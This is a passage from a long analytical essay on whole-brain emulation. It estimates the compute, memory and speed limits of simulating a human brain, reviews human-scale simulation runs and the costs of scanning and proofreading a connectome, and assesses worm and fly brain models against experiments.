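| Tsodyks–Markram synapse, updated every 0.1 ms | 80 |

The five-compartment figure comes from the data files published with the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues. It's less than five times Izhikevich's 1,200 because people count operations differently, especially for exponentials. More importantly, a neuron's synapses need nearly fifty times as many operations as the cell itself. A human neuron has about 2,000 synapses on average, and at 80 operations each, they need 160,000 operations a millisecond.

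The survey's data combine these two models in a scenario for a human brain running in real time, with 86 billion neurons, 170 trillion synapses and 10,000 steps a second:

- synapses: 1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 10,000 steps × 8 operations = 1.36 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s
- neurons: 8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 3.45 × 10⁶ operations a second = 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s
- total: about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

The total matches the one in the data files. Synapses account for 98% of it, so the synapse count is the largest uncertainty within the scenario. The total falls to about 8 × 10¹⁸ with 100 trillion synapses and rises to 8 × 10¹⁹ with 1,000 trillion.

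Although this model includes ion channels and branches, it needs about 700 times less computing than the roadmap's electrophysiology level. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed 10¹⁵ compartments, about 10,000 per neuron, while the survey's scenario has five per neuron. Whether five are enough depends on how much of a neuron's computation happens in its dendrites, and neuroscientists haven't agreed on that.

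### Skipping the idle synapses

The scenario's program updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, whether or not a spike has arrived. Neurons in the cortex fire only about one to five times a second on average. At one spike a second, 9,999 of every 10,000 updates only move *x*, *u* and the current slightly closer to their resting values.

An event-driven program leaves an idle synapse alone until a spike arrives. It can do this because the drift follows a simple formula. If the ready supply was *x*₀ just after the last spike, then after a quiet time *t* it is:

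*x*(*t*) = 1 − (1 − *x*₀) e^(−*t*/τrec)

The program looks up the time of the last spike, uses formulas of this kind to update all three variables to the present, and then applies the new spike. This takes about 100 operations, most of them for the exponentials. A synapse that receives one spike a second therefore needs 100 operations a second instead of 80,000.

That cuts the computation for the synapses 800-fold, but the total for the whole brain only about 44-fold. A Hodgkin–Huxley neuron's voltage doesn't follow a simple formula between spikes, so the program still has to step every neuron forward 10,000 times a second. The synapses now need 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and the neurons still need 3.0 × 10¹⁷, for a total of about 3.2 × 10¹⁷. At the 32-bit peak speed of an H100, that takes about 5,000 chips instead of 210,000.

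With point neurons and fixed synapses, the event-driven total would drop below 10¹⁵ FLOP/s if one-millisecond steps were fine enough. This is why researchers can run models with as many neurons as a human brain.

In practice, programs get much less than the full saving, because the processor spends much of its time waiting for scattered synapse data. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu et al., 2026) describes a human-scale simulation on LineShine, a new supercomputer in Shenzhen. The simulation sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, or 1.1% of the hardware's peak of 2.2 × 10¹⁸. The network between processors was also hard to use fully. Messages carrying spikes averaged 357 bytes, but network links reach full speed only with packets of several thousand bytes, so sending each message alone would have used about 4% of a link's capacity. The team partly solved this by bundling messages going the same way.

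A five-compartment model should use its chips more efficiently than that, because stepping neurons forward in time is regular arithmetic and makes up 95% of the remaining computation. A tenfold reduction is still a safer assumption than a 44-fold one, and would leave about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

Long-term learning could also undo some of the saving. Some plasticity rules depend only on the timing of spikes, and these need little computing because the program applies them when a spike arrives. Others depend on the calcium level inside each synapse, which keeps changing between spikes. Updating calcium in every synapse a thousand times a second, with ten operations per update, would take 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, about five times as much as everything else together. A hundred updates a second would take a tenth of that. The survey's scenario leaves out long-term plasticity, so a brain emulated this way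 could respond for a while but couldn't form a lasting memory.

### How memory sets the number of chips

An idle synapse needs no arithmetic, but the machine still has to store that synapse's state. Zanichelli and colleagues say that memory capacity and the links between chips are now the main hardware bottlenecks for mammalian brains, ahead of processing speed.

A Tsodyks–Markram synapse needs about 16 bytes to record which neuron it connects to and the current values of its variables. For 170 trillion synapses, that is 2.7 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Long-term plasticity adds more variables, which roughly doubles the total. Storing some values as 16-bit numbers reduces it to between 3.5 and 4.5 petabytes, depending on how many values can be stored less precisely.

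An H100 has 80 GB of fast memory. More recent chips, such as Nvidia's B300, have 288 GB.

| What the machine stores | Memory | 80 GB chips | 288 GB chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| All synapses, no long-term plasticity | 2.7 PB | 34,000 | 9,400 |
| All synapses, with long-term plasticity | 5.4 PB | 68,000 | 18,900 |
| The same, partly in 16-bit numbers | 3.5–4.5 PB | 44,000–56,000 | 12,000–16,000 |
| The same, with about 40% of synapses deleted | 2 PB | 25,000 | 6,900 |
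| The same, with about 70% of synapses deleted | 1 PB | 12,500 | 3,500 |

Holding roughly 3 to 5 petabytes would therefore take 37,500 to 62,500 H100s, or 10,400 to 17,400 of the larger chips. Estimates much below 40,000 H100s depend on the last two rows. The argument for deleting synapses is that many are much weaker than others, so a program might drop the weak ones and lose little. Engineers do something similar to shrink artificial neural networks. But nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still behaves properly afterwards, and learning might later strengthen a synapse that is weak now. It is also doubtful that a model missing most of its synapses would count as an emulation.

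These chip counts assume that memory capacity is the limit, which is true only if neurons fire fairly rarely. If each arriving spike makes the chip read and rewrite 64 bytes, one spike a second per synapse requires moving 11 petabytes a second across the machine. An H100 can move about 3 terabytes a second under ideal conditions, and perhaps 10 to 30% of that for scattered data, so the traffic alone would require between 12,000 and 36,000 chips. At three spikes a second it would require 36,000 to 109,000, and memory speed could replace memory capacity as the limit.

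Cheaper kinds of memory might help. Each LineShine node (one computer in the cluster) has 512 GB of the ordinary memory found in any server and 64 GB of the fast kind. The smallest part of the machine that could hold the whole model of Feng and colleagues, with its 100 trillion fixed synapses, was 4,608 nodes. Those nodes have 2.65 petabytes of memory in total, which suggests the petabyte estimates are about right. A machine that relies on ordinary memory needs fewer chips but runs more slowly, because that memory is slower.

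### Why it can't run much faster than a person

An emulation that advances in steps of 0.1 ms must complete each step within 100 microseconds to run in real time, or within 10 microseconds to run at ten times that speed. Adding hardware speeds it up only to a point, because the steps have to happen in order and the chips have to exchange spikes as the emulation runs.

If 20,000 H100s ran the five-compartment model, each chip would hold 4.3 million neurons. Each neuron needs 345 operations a step, so each chip would do about 1.5 billion operations a step, which takes 22 microseconds at its 32-bit peak. Even if spikes travelled between chips instantly and synapses took no time to process, the brain could run no faster than about 4.5 times real time. With 16-bit arithmetic the chip might finish in 11 microseconds, which would raise the limit to nine times real time, though communication would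 probably reduce the speed to around five. Chips with more memory would lower the limit unless their arithmetic were faster in proportion, because each chip would simulate more neurons.

Spreading the neurons over more chips costs more but reduces the time spent on arithmetic, until the network becomes the limit. On LineShine, a message takes about 1.07 microseconds to travel one hop between nodes, but at a hundred times real time the entire simulation step has to finish in 1 microsecond. A machine of this type therefore can't run the emulated engineer who gets through a year of thought in under four days, however many chips it has.

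The ceiling isn't completely fixed, because signals in a real brain are slow. A spike can take many milliseconds to travel from one region to another, and the simulation only has to deliver it by the time it's due. In the LineShine run, the average spike had 76 steps to reach its destination. The shortest delay was a single step, so some messages had to be sent immediately, but if designers could keep every short-delay connection within a single chip, the chips would need to exchange data less often. Special hardware also helps. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) mentions a 2019 model of a cat-sized cerebellum, with a billion simple neurons, that ran in real time on a machine with 1,280 processors. A few times real time is a reasonable guess for a detailed human model on today's general-purpose chips. Purpose-built hardware could be faster, but it's hard to estimate by how much.

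### The human-sized runs so far

Izhikevich ran the first simulation the size of a human brain in October 2005. It had 10¹¹ neurons and almost 10¹⁵ synapses, and a cluster of 27 ordinary processors took 50 days to compute one second of activity. He could not store so many synapses, so the program regenerated them at every step.

*Digital Twin Brain* describes two later simulations on larger machines. IBM's Compass program simulated 65 billion neurons on a Blue Gene/Q supercomputer, and a model of the human cerebellum with 68 billion neurons used all 82,944 nodes of Japan's K computer. The cerebellum has about 80% of the brain's neurons, so simulating it gives a high neuron count. But its neurons have only about 85 synapses each on average, so it has about 6 trillion synapses in total, under 4% of the 170 trillion in the survey's scenario.

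*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), a preprint later published in a journal in 2024, describes the Fudan simulation. Two machines, JUPITER and LineShine, have since handled about twice as many synapses. Futurism's *Computer Brain* reports that Markus Diesmann's team at Jülich in Germany showed that a network the size of the human cerebral cortex could run on JUPITER, Europe's fastest computer. The LineShine run came in 2026.

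| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Times slower than real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | almost 1,000 trillion | 27 processors | 4.3 million |
| Compass, 2012 | 65 billion | 16 trillion | Blue Gene/Q | 388 |
| Fudan, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 graphics processors | 65–119 |
| JUPITER, 2025 | 20 billion | 100 trillion | Thousands of graphics processors | Not reported |
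| LineShine, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes | Not reported |

Feng and colleagues report that the computation took about 48 minutes in their scaling tests, but not how much brain time it covered.

The Fudan result makes the chip counts in the last table look optimistic. The simulation used point neurons and synapses far simpler than the Tsodyks–Markram kind, yet it ran at least 65 times slower than real time on 14,012 processors. This was partly because the processors were old, with 16 GB of memory each, and partly because the neurons fired 7 to 30 times a second, not once a second as assumed earlier. A very well-written program might achieve real-time emulation on a few tens of thousands of H100s, but no published run has come near that.

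A smaller run in 2025 gives a better idea of how much computing a detailed model needs. A group from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions simulated the whole cortex of a mouse on the Fugaku supercomputer. According to the University of Electro-Communications (2025), the model has almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions. It represents each neuron as a branching tree of compartments. The blog post *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025) reports that the simulation ran about 32 times slower than a living mouse. The program used 145,728 nodes, most of the machine, and according to Feng and colleagues it ran at an estimated 7.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

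If the speed and the operation count describe the same run, simulating one second of mouse cortex took about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ operations. Scaling up by the number of neurons gives about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for a human brain in real time, and scaling by synapses gives 1.5 × 10²¹. Both figures are rough because the human brain has a different mix of cells, including billions of small cerebellar neurons with few branches. But they are more than a hundred times the survey's scenario and within a factor of ten of Sandberg and Bostrom's 10²² for electrophysiology, so the old estimate for this level seems to have been good. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who helped lead the project and also co-wrote the survey, called the simulation "a technical milestone" in GeekWire.

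### A test of capacity

Like the Fudan model, the other human-sized runs aren't emulations, because nobody had a human wiring map to build them from. On LineShine, the team divided the brain into about 20,000 blocks and used MRI scans to estimate how many neurons each block contains and how strongly the blocks connect. They placed a standard circuit of integrate-and-fire neurons inside each block. The program then drew the individual synapses, weights and delays at random.

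To save memory, the team also wrote a version that doesn't store synapses. It keeps a starting number, or seed, for a random-number generator, and uses it to recreate a neuron's synapses exactly each time the neuron fires. In a test, this method and a more compact index cut memory use to 21.8% of the original. Izhikevich used much the same method in 2005. It works only because nothing in the simulation depends on which neurons are connected. A different seed would change every synapse, and the result would suit the researchers equally well. In a real brain, the pattern of connections is a large part of what the animal has learned, and no seed could reproduce it.

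The model's synapses also never change, because Feng and colleagues judged the biological evidence too thin to set the parameters for plasticity across a whole brain. The model has no body, and its published output is a set of spike plots for 5,638 neurons in the cortical region that handles touch, under "normal" and "epilepsy" settings. Firing is steady in the first and more irregular in the second. It is reasonable to want this difference from a model of epilepsy, but a very large number of differently wired networks would also produce it.

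The Fudan group compared their model with a real person in more detail. They adjusted its parameters until its activity matched brain scans they had made while the person looked at pictures. Zanichelli and colleagues report a correlation above 0.98 in the regions that received the input and 0.75 across the cortex as a whole. The model's activity also predicted how people rated the emotional content of images, with a correlation of 0.655. But each point in the scans was a cube three millimetres across, which holds about two million neurons on average, and a model can get their average activity right with almost any arrangement of the neurons inside. Matching these scans shows that the model simulates blood flow in the brain fairly well, but it gives very little evidence about whether the internal dynamics are right.

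The runs are useful as tests of capacity because they show that existing machines can hold about as many neurons and synapses as a human brain has and can pass spikes between them. For simple neurons, the remaining gap in speed is probably a factor of a hundred or so, which better chips and programs could close. The gap is far larger for branched neurons like those in the mouse model. To turn the LineShine model into a candidate for emulation, researchers would have to replace its 100 trillion random synapses with synapses measured from a scan.

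## What would it cost to scan a brain?

To measure a brain's synapses, researchers have to image the whole brain in enough detail to see each synapse. Estimates of the cost for a mouse range from about $100 million to more than $20 billion. Scaling up to a human brain gives estimates from a few billion dollars to several trillion, depending on the type of microscope and how much neuron tracing people still have to do by hand.

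### From tissue to wiring diagram

Technicians preserve a brain by pumping chemicals through its blood vessels, then remove it and cut it into pieces. Laboratories routinely handle pieces a millimetre thick, but larger brains are harder to cut smoothly. For electron microscopy, technicians stain the tissue with osmium or another heavy metal so that cell membranes stand out. They usually then use a diamond knife to cut it into slices 30 to 100 nanometres (nm) thick. Some laboratories instead use an ion beam, which removes 5 to 20 nm from the surface of a block between photographs.

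Even a very low error rate in the software's tracing ruins the map, because neurons are so long. At 20 nm per image, an axon (the fibre that carries a neuron's output) one millimetre long passes through 50,000 images. If the software lost track of it once every 10,000 images on average, it would have about a 0.7% chance (e⁻⁵) of following the whole millimetre correctly. Proofreaders have to find and fix both the errors that split one neuron into pieces and those that merge two neurons into one.

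Researchers have finished mapping very little mammalian brain tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the best-known cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, from the MICrONS project, contains about 120,000 neurons, and that people had proofread about 1,700 of their axons by January 2025. The project took seven years and more than 150 scientists, according to Superinteressante's *Cientistas revelam o mapa mais detalhado do cérebro de um mamífero*. The first release of the largest human sample, also about a cubic millimetre, included 104 proofread cells out of some 16,000.

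The cost of imaging depends heavily on the size of the voxels, the three-dimensional pixels that make up the images. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) calls for voxels of a few tens of nanometres, while Zanichelli and colleagues say the field usually asks for 10 to 20 nm. Shrinking the voxels from 25 nm to 10 nm multiplies their number by almost 16. SYNAPSE, a group of X-ray laboratories in Asia and the Pacific, has reached a speed of one cubic millimetre a minute. At that speed, scanning a human brain would take a little over two years. But SYNAPSE works at a resolution of 300 nm, which is too coarse to show synapses. A scan at 10 nm would have 27,000 times as many voxels.

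### Slicing and swelling

A light microscope normally can't separate points closer than about 250 nm sideways or 550 nm in depth. Expansion microscopy gets around this by enlarging the tissue. Technicians embed a piece of fixed brain in a gel, treat it so that its proteins can move apart, and add water, which swells the gel and spreads the proteins out while roughly keeping their arrangement. Repeating this with more gels swells the tissue further, and the full procedure takes four or five days. After sixteenfold expansion, 250 nm under the microscope corresponds to about 16 nm of the original brain. The volume grows 4,096-fold, so a human brain would become nearly five cubic metres of gel.

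The most relevant demonstration is LICONN, a method published in 2025. Its developers swelled mouse cortex about sixteenfold, imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours with a standard light microscope, and traced the neurons about as accurately as the best electron-microscope projects do. The table compares it with the fastest electron microscopes, which scan with 91 beams at once.

| | Electron microscopy | Expansion microscopy (LICONN) |
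|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Under 10 nm sideways; depth usually limited by slice thickness | About 20 nm sideways, 50 nm in depth |
| Sustained speed | 100–200 million voxels a second | 17 million voxels a second |
| Tissue imaged per microscope per year | 3–6 mm³ | About 1.3 mm³ |
| Price of one microscope | $0.5–10 million | A few hundred thousand dollars |
| Molecules shown | Very few | Chosen proteins, labelled with antibodies |
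| Largest volume traced densely | About 1 mm³ | About 0.001 mm³ |

Light microscopes are slower than electron microscopes but may already image more tissue per dollar of equipment. For each million dollars of purchase price, a $5 million electron microscope at top speed images about 1.3 mm³ a year, and a $300,000 light microscope images about 4.5 mm³. However, the light-microscope method involves swelling the tissue, and it may not work on large pieces because uneven swelling would distort the map. A grant listed by HigherGov, a database of government funding, is for testing whether regions larger than a cubic millimetre can be expanded sixteenfold, which would be about ten times the current state of the art.

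Expansion microscopy also shows molecules that electron microscopes mostly miss. Antibodies carrying dyes can enter the swollen tissue and attach to particular proteins. The LICONN team used them to tell excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones and to find gap junctions, the direct electrical links between cells. Another group imaged more than 20 proteins in one piece of mouse brain by staining it repeatedly. The tissue must be imaged again after each round of staining, so four rounds take roughly four times as long as one. The LICONN team also trained software to predict the locations of some proteins from the structural image alone, which could make some of those rounds unnecessary.

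### The price of a neuron

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the full cost of a finished neuron, from preparing the tissue to proofreading, in 2025 dollars. They put it at about $16,500 for the original worm map of 1986, which works out to $5 million for 300 neurons, and about $100 for recent larval zebrafish projects. Multiplying by the number of neurons gives totals for larger brains:

| Cost per neuron | Mouse (70 million neurons) | Human (86 billion neurons) |
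|---|---|---|
| $100 | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $10 | $700 million | $860 billion |
| $1 | $70 million | $86 billion |

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the survey's materials, shows the price approaching $1 a neuron by 2030. It marks budgets of $1 billion for a mouse brain and $100 billion for a human brain, or about $14 and $1.16 a neuron.

To reach $1 by 2030, the price would have to fall much faster than it has in the past. Between 1986 and 2025 it fell 165-fold, halving about every five years. To fall another hundredfold in five years, it would have to halve every nine months. At the old pace it would reach $1 around 2060. Even the old pace is uncertain, because it is based on projects in three kinds of animal and experts' estimates of current costs, and proofreading of the zebrafish maps is still under way.

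The table also assumes the same cost per neuron in every species. A mouse brain has about 20 times as much tissue per neuron as a fly brain, and a human brain about 50 times as much, so there is more to image. Mammalian neurons also have more complicated branches. Zanichelli and colleagues report that proofreading the local axon of one pyramidal cell, the main excitatory type in the cortex, takes about 40 hours in the MICrONS images, or $400 at $10 an hour. Truckenbrodt's proposal for brain-inspired computing gives 30 hours and £1,000 per neuron. The hours are similar, so most of the difference in cost comes from the hourly rate.

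Newer images and software are reducing the work. Proofreading was about five times more efficient in a recent set of images from the mouse hippocampus. The same gain in the cortex would lower the cost of proofreading a pyramidal cell's axon to about $80, excluding imaging and the other steps. The cost per mouse neuron may therefore only now be approaching the $100 figure, which is for fish neurons.

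### Two prices for a mouse

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated the cost of mapping a whole mouse brain by electron microscopy. According to Asimov Press, the estimate was $200–300 million for imaging, with 20 microscopes running for about five years, and another $7–21 billion for proofreading. The project could take up to 17 years. Wellcome's *Scaling connectomics* estimates that proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years. E11 Bio (2024), a nonprofit that develops brain-mapping methods, adapted the estimate and included $400 million a year for two years to align the images and trace neurons by software.

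Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the survey, argued in his 2026 essay for Asimov Press that the job could now take about five years and cost $100 million, or $1.43 a neuron. Proofreading accounts for most of the gap between the estimates, but imaging and software alone would cost about $1 billion at the earlier prices. Schons expects expansion microscopy to make imaging and tracing easier, and two other advances to reduce the proofreading.

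One approach is protein barcoding, which E11 Bio is developing under the name PRISM. Viruses carry the genes for a set of marker proteins into the brain, and each neuron makes a random combination of these proteins. Antibodies then reveal the combination, which software can use to recognise two fragments as parts of the same cell, even across damaged tissue. The software therefore no longer has to follow the fibre through every image.

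With 25 markers, each either present or absent, there are 2²⁵ or about 34 million possible codes. A human brain has so many neurons that over 2,000 would share each code, but this matters mainly when two of them are connected. If each of 80 billion neurons connects to 4,000 others, the number that share a code with a partner is about:

80 billion × 4,000 ÷ 34 million ≈ 10 million

That is one neuron in 8,000. Zanichelli and colleagues think this compares well with the error rates of electron microscopy, and the neurons' positions would resolve some of the ambiguous cases.

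Getting the markers into every neuron is harder. A recently developed virus, injected into the bloodstream, reaches only 5 to 20% of brain cells, and the markers also have to spread evenly through each cell, out to the ends of its axon. E11 Bio's *Scalable brain circuit mapping for transformative neuroscience* shows a sparse set of neurons that PRISM reconstructed in 0.01 mm³ of mouse hippocampus. A mouse brain is about 50,000 times larger, and a connectome must include every neuron.

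The other advance is PATHFINDER, a tracing system from Google Research. It generates many ways of joining fragments into neurons, and a second model that covers a wider area rates how plausible the resulting shapes are. In a 2025 preprint, its developers reported an 84-fold increase in proofreading speed, to 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. The gain applies to one high-quality kind of electron-microscope image, and Zanichelli and colleagues say it still needs to be confirmed on other data.

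In theory, these methods could barely meet Schons's figure of $100 million. Using LICONN at its present speed, 75 light microscopes could image a mouse brain in five years, and at $300,000 each they would cost about $22 million. If PATHFINDER's speed is measured per hour of a proofreader's time, checking the whole brain would take about 7.4 million hours, or 3,700 person-years, which would cost $74 million at $10 an hour. That would leave only about $4 million for chemicals, computing and the staff who prepare the tissue.

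At the $35 to $105 an hour that Wellcome's figures imply, the same proofreading would cost $260–780 million and exceed the budget. The calculation also assumes that PATHFINDER works as well on images of swollen tissue as on electron-microscope images, which nobody has shown. The first mouse brain seems more likely to cost between a few hundred million and a billion dollars, unless barcodes eliminate most of the proofreading.

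### Scaling up to a human

Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty 91-beam electron microscopes, each recording 200 million voxels a second continuously, would need about four years to image a mouse brain at 10 nm, or about 80 microscope-years. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so it would need about 192,000 microscope-years. This is reasonably close to another estimate they cite, that 30,000 microscopes could image a human brain in a decade, or 300,000 microscope-years.

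It's much less clear what a microscope-year costs. If a microscope costs $1 million to buy and another $1 million to maintain over four years, each microscope-year costs $500,000 and scanning a human brain costs about $100 billion. But Wellcome's estimate for the mouse implies $2–3 million per microscope-year, which would raise the human total to $380–580 billion. The survey's price ranges for microscopes and maintenance give totals from about $40 billion to $1.3 trillion. The usual figure of $100 billion therefore depends on fairly cheap machines, though an order for tens of thousands would probably lower the price.

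Expansion microscopy could be far cheaper. Scanning a human brain with LICONN's present equipment would take about 890,000 microscope-years. Light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate a whole plane of tissue at a time, cost $175,000 to $250,000 each and can already record voxels about 56 times as fast, but existing light-sheet systems don't show enough detail to trace every neuron. If engineers combined their speed with LICONN's degree of expansion, the scan would take about 16,000 microscope-years.

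Finishing the scan in one year would take 16,000 of these microscopes, which would cost $2.8–4 billion to buy. Spreading the work over four years would take only 4,000, at $0.7–1 billion. Estimates of the total cost can therefore differ by a factor of four even when they assume the same technology. Extra rounds of staining would raise all of these estimates.

These figures cover only the microscopes. Preparing the tissue might still be affordable. It would take about 900 person-years if technicians could process the brain as 1.2 million one-millimetre blocks and spent an hour and a half on each. Aligning and tracing would cost far more. Scaling up E11 Bio's figure of $800 million for a mouse brain to a human brain gives nearly $2 trillion.

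For the human cubic millimetre, experts spent over 3.5 hours correcting each neuron. At that rate, correcting a whole brain would take 300 billion hours, or about 150 million person-years. At PATHFINDER's reported speed, it would take 18 billion hours and cost around $180 billion at $10 an hour. Producing a complete human connectome for a few billion dollars would require software that traces neurons with almost no human help, at roughly a thousandth of the computing cost assumed for the mouse.

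Forrest Collman of the Allen Institute, who leads one of the mouse projects, told Zimmer (2025) of The New York Times that the human brain "right now feels like outside the range of what is possible".

### Storing the images

At 10 nm and two bytes per voxel, images of a mouse brain would fill about one exabyte, or a million terabytes. Images of a human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a thousand exabytes). The world's digital storage totaled roughly 16 zettabytes in 2025, so one human scan would take up at least an eighth of it. With 25 nm voxels, the mouse images would fill 64 petabytes and the human images 128 to 180 exabytes.

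Cloud storage costs about $20 per terabyte per month. At that price, storing the uncompressed 10 nm images for a year would cost $240 million for a mouse, more than twice Schons's whole budget, and $480–670 billion for a human. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a compression method that shrinks electron-microscope images up to 128-fold without making neurons harder to trace. At 128-fold compression, a year's storage would cost about $2 million for the mouse and $4–5 billion for the human. Buying disks would probably be cheaper than renting the space.

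The system would have to compress the images as they came in. A one-year human scan would produce about 600 terabits a second, or 5 after compression. The detectors at CERN's Large Hadron Collider already produce about 8,000 terabits a second, which their electronics reduce to 400 on the spot, so moving the data shouldn't be a fundamental obstacle for a well-funded project. Deciding how much detail to discard is harder. Zanichelli and colleagues think early projects should keep enough to show the structures inside each cell, because nobody yet knows which of them an emulation needs.

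### The mouse projects in late 2026

Nobody has published a connectome of a whole mouse brain. NIH's *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)* describes the main American effort as an anticipated ten-year programme to develop the necessary methods. The programme's largest electron-microscopy projects are aiming for 10 mm³, about 2% of a mouse brain.

Allen Institute's *Projects launch to map brain connections in mouse and macaque* describes one project, the institute's plan to map a 10 mm³ piece of brain. Its grant record in NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS* lists $5.6 million for 2024 and an end date of August 2028. Another project, led from Harvard, received $3.3 million in 2024 to map the hippocampus and neighbouring areas. Its images will cover 10 mm³ and may exceed tens of petabytes, according to the project summary in NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS*.

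The funding hasn't been secure. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled two mouse-mapping grants, together worth more than $4 million, as part of its cuts at Harvard, according to The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts*. NIH has since invited applications for work on scalable methods, with deadlines in July 2026 and February 2027. In Britain, UKRI's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* describes a programme that also aims to scale up to the mouse brain.

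So far, complete brain maps exist only for much smaller animals. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain, made with the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia. The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* reports that the work took about four years and that the researchers hope to use the same methods on vertebrates such as mice. A mouse brain has about 500 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's and 10,000 times the volume. At their 2024 level, the Allen Institute and Harvard grants together would total $100 million after about eleven years.

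## Do a wiring map and known mechanisms give a working brain?

Premise 2 of the brute-force argument holds that a model of the parts is enough even if nobody understands the whole. Researchers can already test this because they have complete wiring maps of a few small animals. The premise's clearest success so far is a simulation of a computer chip, the MOS 6502 microprocessor from 1975. Enthusiasts in the Visual6502 project photographed the chip, traced its 3,510 transistors and the wires between them, and wrote a program that treats each transistor as a switch. The simulated chip ran Donkey Kong and other games of the period.

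In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording then studied the simulated chip as if it were a brain. They recorded its activity and disabled its transistors one at a time. Some transistors, when disabled, stopped only one game. A neuroscientist who found cells like that in a brain might have concluded that they were specific to Donkey Kong, but these transistors did basic operations that the game happened to rely on. The usual analyses found patterns in the data without revealing how the processor works.

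This is a warning about trying to understand brains rather than emulate them. The program ran the games without any of those analyses, as expected under premise 2. The chip was an easy case, though, because engineers already knew how a transistor behaves, nearly all transistors behave alike, and the wiring never changes. The study also suggests that if an emulation doesn't work the first time, its builders might not be able to find the faulty part, even with complete recordings.

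### Forty years with the worm's wiring

John White and colleagues published the wiring of *C. elegans* in 1986, and Zanichelli and colleagues count about ten complete worm maps today. The maps don't directly show whether a synapse excites or inhibits the receiving cell, or how strongly. Many worm neurons don't spike, so a modeller can't simply give them all the same threshold. Researchers have made direct electrical recordings from only a minority of the worm's neurons, because the cells are tiny and sit inside a pressurised body.

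Some signals between neurons don't travel through synapses. Randi and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, used light to activate worm neurons one at a time and measured the responses of others, covering 23,433 pairs. The responses often differed from what the wiring predicts. One reason is that neurons release neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can drift to cells the releasing neuron has no synapse with.

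OpenWorm, an international collaboration that relied heavily on volunteers, set out to simulate the whole worm in software. *OpenWorm* (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014) describes a modular program that combines models of neurons with a simulation of soft tissue. A later overview, also titled *OpenWorm*, reports that by 2018 the project had connected a tool for building networks of the worm's neurons to a simulated body that moves in fluid or gel. Users can delete a component and see what changes. The body crawls convincingly, but in early demonstrations it was driven by a preset wave of muscle contractions, not by the simulated neurons.

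In BAAIWorm, the 2024 model with 136 neurons, the neurons do drive the body. Its developers adjusted the synapse strengths until the simulated neurons' activity rose and fell together much as in recordings from living worms. Because the model was tuned to match those recordings, the match is weak evidence that the mechanism is right. A better test would be to silence the same neuron in the model and in a living worm and compare the results. The model also can't learn, because its synapses stay fixed after tuning, and it represents a typical worm rather than a particular one.

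Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. With so few people working on it, the lack of a worm emulation doesn't show that one is impossible. But the worm does show that mapping the wiring can be easier than turning the map into a working emulation.

### A fly brain with one adjustable number

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues turned a map of the adult fly brain into a working network by giving every neuron the same simple rule. The map showed which of 127,400 neurons connect and by how many synapses. Software predicted which signalling chemical each neuron releases from the images used to make the map, and the predicted chemical determined whether the neuron excites or inhibits others in the model.

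Everything else was the same for all neurons. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, who reused the model, list the shared values:

- a resting voltage of −52 mV and a spike threshold of −45 mV
- time constants of 20 ms for the cell and 5 ms for its synapses
- a delay of 1.8 ms before a spike reaches the next cell, and a pause of 2.2 ms after each spike
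- a strength of 0.275 mV for each synapse, positive or negative

Shiu and colleagues took every number but the last from earlier fly research. They chose the last one so that sugar would activate MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding organ. That choice partly built in the link between sugar and MN9, but not the roles of the neurons between them.

The researchers tested 106 cell types in the fly's feeding region. They switched on each type in the model to see whether MN9 fired, and then used light to switch on the same type in living flies to see whether the proboscis moved.

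| | Proboscis moved | Proboscis didn't move |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted movement | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted none | 4 | 91 |

The model was right for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But only 14 types moved the proboscis, so always predicting no movement would have scored 87%. More impressively, ten of the model's eleven predictions of movement were correct. When the team shuffled the connection strengths, sugar activated MN9 in one of 100 simulations instead of every time, so the result depended on the measured wiring.

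*Муха на экране*, an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, reports that 91% of the 164 predictions the researchers could check against experiments were correct, or 84% excluding the tests that used light. These predictions all concern feeding or antennal grooming.

The model's errors also suggest what it is missing. In living flies, a cell type named Phantom triggers feeding, but in the model it has no effect. Phantom probably works by inhibiting another inhibitory cell. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so Phantom has nothing to inhibit. Another type, Usnea, is important for feeding in real flies but not in the model. When Shiu and colleagues disrupted a gene that Usnea needs to make neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced, so the cell probably depends on a chemical signal that the model leaves out.

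### Finding the missing numbers by training

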